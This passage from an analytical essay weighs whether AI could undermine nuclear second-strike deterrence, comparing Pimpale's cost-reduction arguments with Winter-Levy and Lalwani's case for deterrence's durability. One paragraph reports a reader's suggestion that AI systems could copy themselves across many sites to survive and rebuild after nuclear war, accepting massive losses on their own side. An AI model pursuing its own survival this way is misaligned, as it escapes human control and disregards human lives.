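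That matters less as long as nuclear retaliation remains secure, and the weapons that might endanger it are much easier to count. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) mentions possible treaty limits on satellite constellations, missile interceptors and the computing power that countries use for military research. He doubts the leading country would agree, since only the country behind would gain. The ABM Treaty gives some reason for hope, because American officials accepted limits on their missile defenses. But they expected Congress to keep that system small anyway, and a country that expects to win an AI race would be giving up much more.

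### When the comparison holds again

Resilience looked nearly harmless to deterrence in the example because the rival could still do 1,000 units of nuclear harm. Suppose that AI helps the protected country build effective missile defenses, or find its rival's submarines and mobile launchers, and that the expected nuclear harm falls to 20. The total expected harm from the rival's retaliation would then be 60 units without resilience and 30 with it, so the same backups would remove half of what still deters the protected country. A rival that sees a country building both a resilient power grid and Golden Dome therefore has reason to consider them together.

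The comparison would also hold if AI attacks became as destructive as nuclear ones. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that new technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons. If nuclear and AI retaliation could each do 1,000 units of harm, a defense that removed three-quarters of the AI harm would cut the total from 2,000 to 1,250.

A bid for superintelligence could have a similar effect before any new weapon exists. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI in a mathematical model. In the standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

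*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) ÷ *π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and *I* is a cost the attacker pays either way. With *D* at 1,000 and *I* at 10, the prize has to exceed 1,020 if the strike has a 50 percent chance of success, but only about 122 if the chance is 90 percent. Secure retaliation makes *π* very small and the necessary prize enormous, so waiting is safe.

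The model's AGI race has no equivalent of a second strike. The country that comes second ends up with almost nothing, so neither country gains safety by waiting. This conclusion follows from the assumption that AGI lets the winner dominate in every field, including the nuclear one, which nuclear strategists dispute. But a government that shared the assumption would expect its own deterrent to stop working if its rival built AGI first. It might then see its rival's resilience as a way to withstand sabotage and cyberattacks until the rival's AGI project succeeded.

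An extreme form of resilience would also directly weaken the threat of nuclear retaliation. A reader commenting on the online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that AI systems could store copies of themselves in many places and rebuild after a nuclear war. An AI might accept the destruction of 99 percent of its own side if the enemy were destroyed completely. The essayist agreed that anyone who can rebuild easily is harder to deter, and worried that leaders whose economies no longer needed human workers might take more risks with their citizens' lives. Nobody is close to having such an economy. Self-repairing factories and dispersed data centers might be steps toward one, though hospital generators are not.

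### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* that AI will probably not undermine nuclear deterrence. To escape retaliation, they write, a country would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons, cut the communications that would order their use, or intercept the missiles after launch. In an interview that Rodriguez recorded for 80,000 Hours in November 2025, they explained why each is so hard.

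Submarines are the hardest weapons to find because seawater blocks radar and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes to find them, but the submarine's owner could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses even one has probably gained nothing.

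AI is better suited to finding missile launchers on trucks, because the United States already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Narrowing the search area would also reduce the number of warheads needed to bombard it. But China and Russia could cover roads with netting, build decoys or make the trucks drive faster, none of which requires AI as good as America's.

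Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to disrupt command systems, and the hardest to assess. Even a successful attack might only delay the order to retaliate. Some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case Britain is destroyed, and Russia reportedly still has a Soviet system, Perimeter, for retaliating after the loss of its leaders. AI could help missile defenses tell warheads from decoys, but the attacker controls the data the AI learns from and could stage misleading tests.

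All of these efforts would have to succeed at the same time, and nobody could rehearse them against the real targets. A president would be risking the country on the assumption that a program had found every weapon. The United States also had a nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union.

Goldstein and Salib cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicts that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They are unsure whether he is right, since nuclear weapons are old and fairly simple machines, hackers cannot reach them directly, and countries would protect them further if they saw the danger coming. But some of those protections, such as systems that launch automatically unless someone keeps stopping them, would make accidental war more likely.

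Pimpale's argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on superintelligence or unknown physics. He thinks that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten for the leading country, which could then afford radar and laser satellites to detect submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000.

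That last step is a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he predicts would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the defender would still have to shoot at decoys and allow for misses. Pimpale's own evidence also makes a tenfold reduction look difficult. At two rocket companies he examined, research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all that work for free, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain, mostly for building and launching the rockets. A tenfold reduction would require cutting those remaining costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. He expects some savings there, because engineers do part of the production work and specialized components cost far more than their materials, but his prediction does not depend on better robots.

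*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale's longer article, assumes a surprise attack in peacetime, which makes the attacker's task easier. Most of the victim's weapons would be at known locations in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons, and only a few submarines would be at sea. Missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in less than ten minutes, before the victim's leaders could order a reply. Interceptors would then stop missiles launched by the surviving forces. But the plan calls for about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and a rival that saw them going up could send more submarines to sea and keep its launchers on the road. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to prepare, which is enough time for a rival to take these simple precautions, though perhaps not to build many new submarines.

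The main disagreement is over which side adapts faster. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the country protecting its arsenal to keep up, because hiding weapons costs less than finding them and every weapon that survives counts. Pimpale expects a country with better AI to defeat each countermeasure faster than its rival can invent the next, but concedes that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually much easier than building a defense against it. AI may also help the side hiding its weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist, the historian of civil defense, who thinks AI could act as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective. The Modern War Institute essay gives the example of underwater drones that imitate the sound of a missile submarine.

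*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between the two that varies by country. It argues that nuclear weapons give a country time, which is useful only if the country can develop its own AI. The United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a large arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might slowly lose influence without anyone attacking it. The smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm. Judging countries separately seems more useful than giving a single verdict, though the paper may underrate how well cheap decoys would protect even a country that is far behind in AI.

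Strategists also disagree about how complete a disarming strike would have to be to undermine deterrence. Many academics think that if AI helped the United States destroy 90 percent of China's weapons, the remaining 10 percent would still deter it. American policymakers have long assumed that limiting the damage is worthwhile, because losing twenty cities is much worse than losing two. If the policymakers are right, AI could weaken deterrence well before it made a perfect first strike possible, and resilience would matter sooner too.

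On present evidence, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger case, at least for China and Russia, because an attacker must succeed everywhere at once with methods it has never tested. They accept that a very rapid advance in AI could change this by leaving one country's weapons exposed for a time before it could respond. Even if that danger never arrives, a country that fears for its missiles might build more warheads, let junior officers launch them, or shorten the procedure for ordering a strike. *Against racing to AGI* warns that such a country would have to take even ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Horowitz (2026) similarly expects governments that trust their second-strike forces to be less likely to automate them in dangerous ways.

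A government in that state of mind would be the most likely to see a resilience program as preparation for war. It could watch for some of the developments that would justify its fear, since interceptors and ocean sensors take years to install and are hard to hide. But Winter-Levy points out that better analysis of existing intelligence is much less visible. China might never learn that an American model had begun to find Chinese launchers in photographs the United States already had.
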